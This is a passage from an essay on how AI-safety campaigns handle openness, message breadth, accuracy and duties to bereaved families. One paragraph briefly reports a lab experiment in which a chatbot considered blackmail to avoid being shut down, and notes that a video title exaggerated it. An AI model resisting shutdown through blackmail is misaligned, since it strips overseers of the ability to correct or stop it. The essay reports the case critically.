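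Sponsored videos are less clear-cut. The newspaper reports that AI safety groups pay online creators to cover AI, and that some of the videos never mention the groups' most extreme fears. A viewer who sees the sponsor's name may still not know what the sponsor wants. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend using everyday concerns to create "policy demand" for measures against AI risks, which could cause the same problem. They published this strategy openly, but few parents who see an advertisement about chatbots will look up the research behind it.

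Openness won't stop every accusation. Erickson (2026), in *AI CEOs are their own worst enemy*, blames the fear of data centres on a "well-organized propaganda campaign". An open campaign can answer that charge by pointing to what it has said all along.

### When a campaign tries to stand for everything

A campaign can lose its purpose even if it hides nothing. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety limited its statement on extinction to 22 words. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, its director, Dan Hendrycks, explained that a menu of 30 possible interventions "dilutes the message". The Pro-Human AI Declaration's longer list of 33 principles attracted unions and churches, but a politician could satisfy many of its supporters by adopting the five easiest and ignoring superintelligence.

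Frame extension like this can start the quarrels that Benford and Snow described, especially when resources are limited. If a group founded to prevent extinction has one employee to cover both a copyright hearing and a bill on advanced models, supporters of one issue will lose out.

Adding other grievances to a campaign can also drive away people who joined for the original cause, as it nearly did with the marcher in London who objected to chants about big technology companies. Masley thinks campaigners who recruit with false claims about water will attract people who don't check claims, which worries him because preventing an unfamiliar catastrophe requires careful judgement.

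But staying narrow also keeps people out. One reader commented under a second posting of *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* that they would join a movement about the visible harms of AI but not one concerned only with extinction, because they thought the arguments for extinction risk were wrong. Transformer suggests that the attack on Sam Altman's home may have been a foreseeable result of raising the alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn anger into political action. That is speculation about one man, though the general worry is reasonable.

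Frame bridging avoids some of these problems. Two groups can campaign together for a testing law while each keeps its own name, members and reasons, so both still have a clear purpose if the alliance fails.

### What does a campaign owe to bereaved families?

No leaflet can mention everything, so leaving out extinction isn't dishonest in itself. Immanuel Kant argued that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if it depends on keeping its principle secret. A group could tell parents that it fears extinction most but also wants to protect their children, and many would still accept its help. But it would probably lose their support if it admitted that it wanted their story only until it had enough members for its real campaign.

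The campaign's claims also have to be accurate. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI, told the Inquirer that his video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot considered blackmail to avoid a shutdown flopped at first. He then changed "blackmail" to "murder" in the title, based on a detail in the research paper, and the video reached 10 million views. The detail came from a test scenario, so the title misleads anyone who doesn't know that no real person was in danger. Weiss-Blatt reports a clearer error by Karen Hao, who warns in the documentary that data centres could leave people short of drinking water. Hao had to correct a water figure in her book that was wrong by a factor of 4,500. Campaigners who repeat such claims because they are useful mislead the neighbours they say they are helping.

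Accuracy matters even more when a child has died. The coroner in Molly Russell's case found that online content had contributed to her death and that she was suffering from depression, so a campaign that says an app killed her goes beyond his findings.

Families should also know a campaign's main aim before they agree to speak for it, because their interests may conflict with the campaign's. Suppose Congress offered strict rules on children's chatbots in exchange for blocking all state laws on the most advanced models. Many bereaved parents would accept and a group that fears extinction would refuse, both with good reason. If the group controlled the campaign, its refusal would leave other children unprotected for an aim the parents had never shared. The group should explain this conflict at the start and let the families decide whether to accept an offer made in their children's names.
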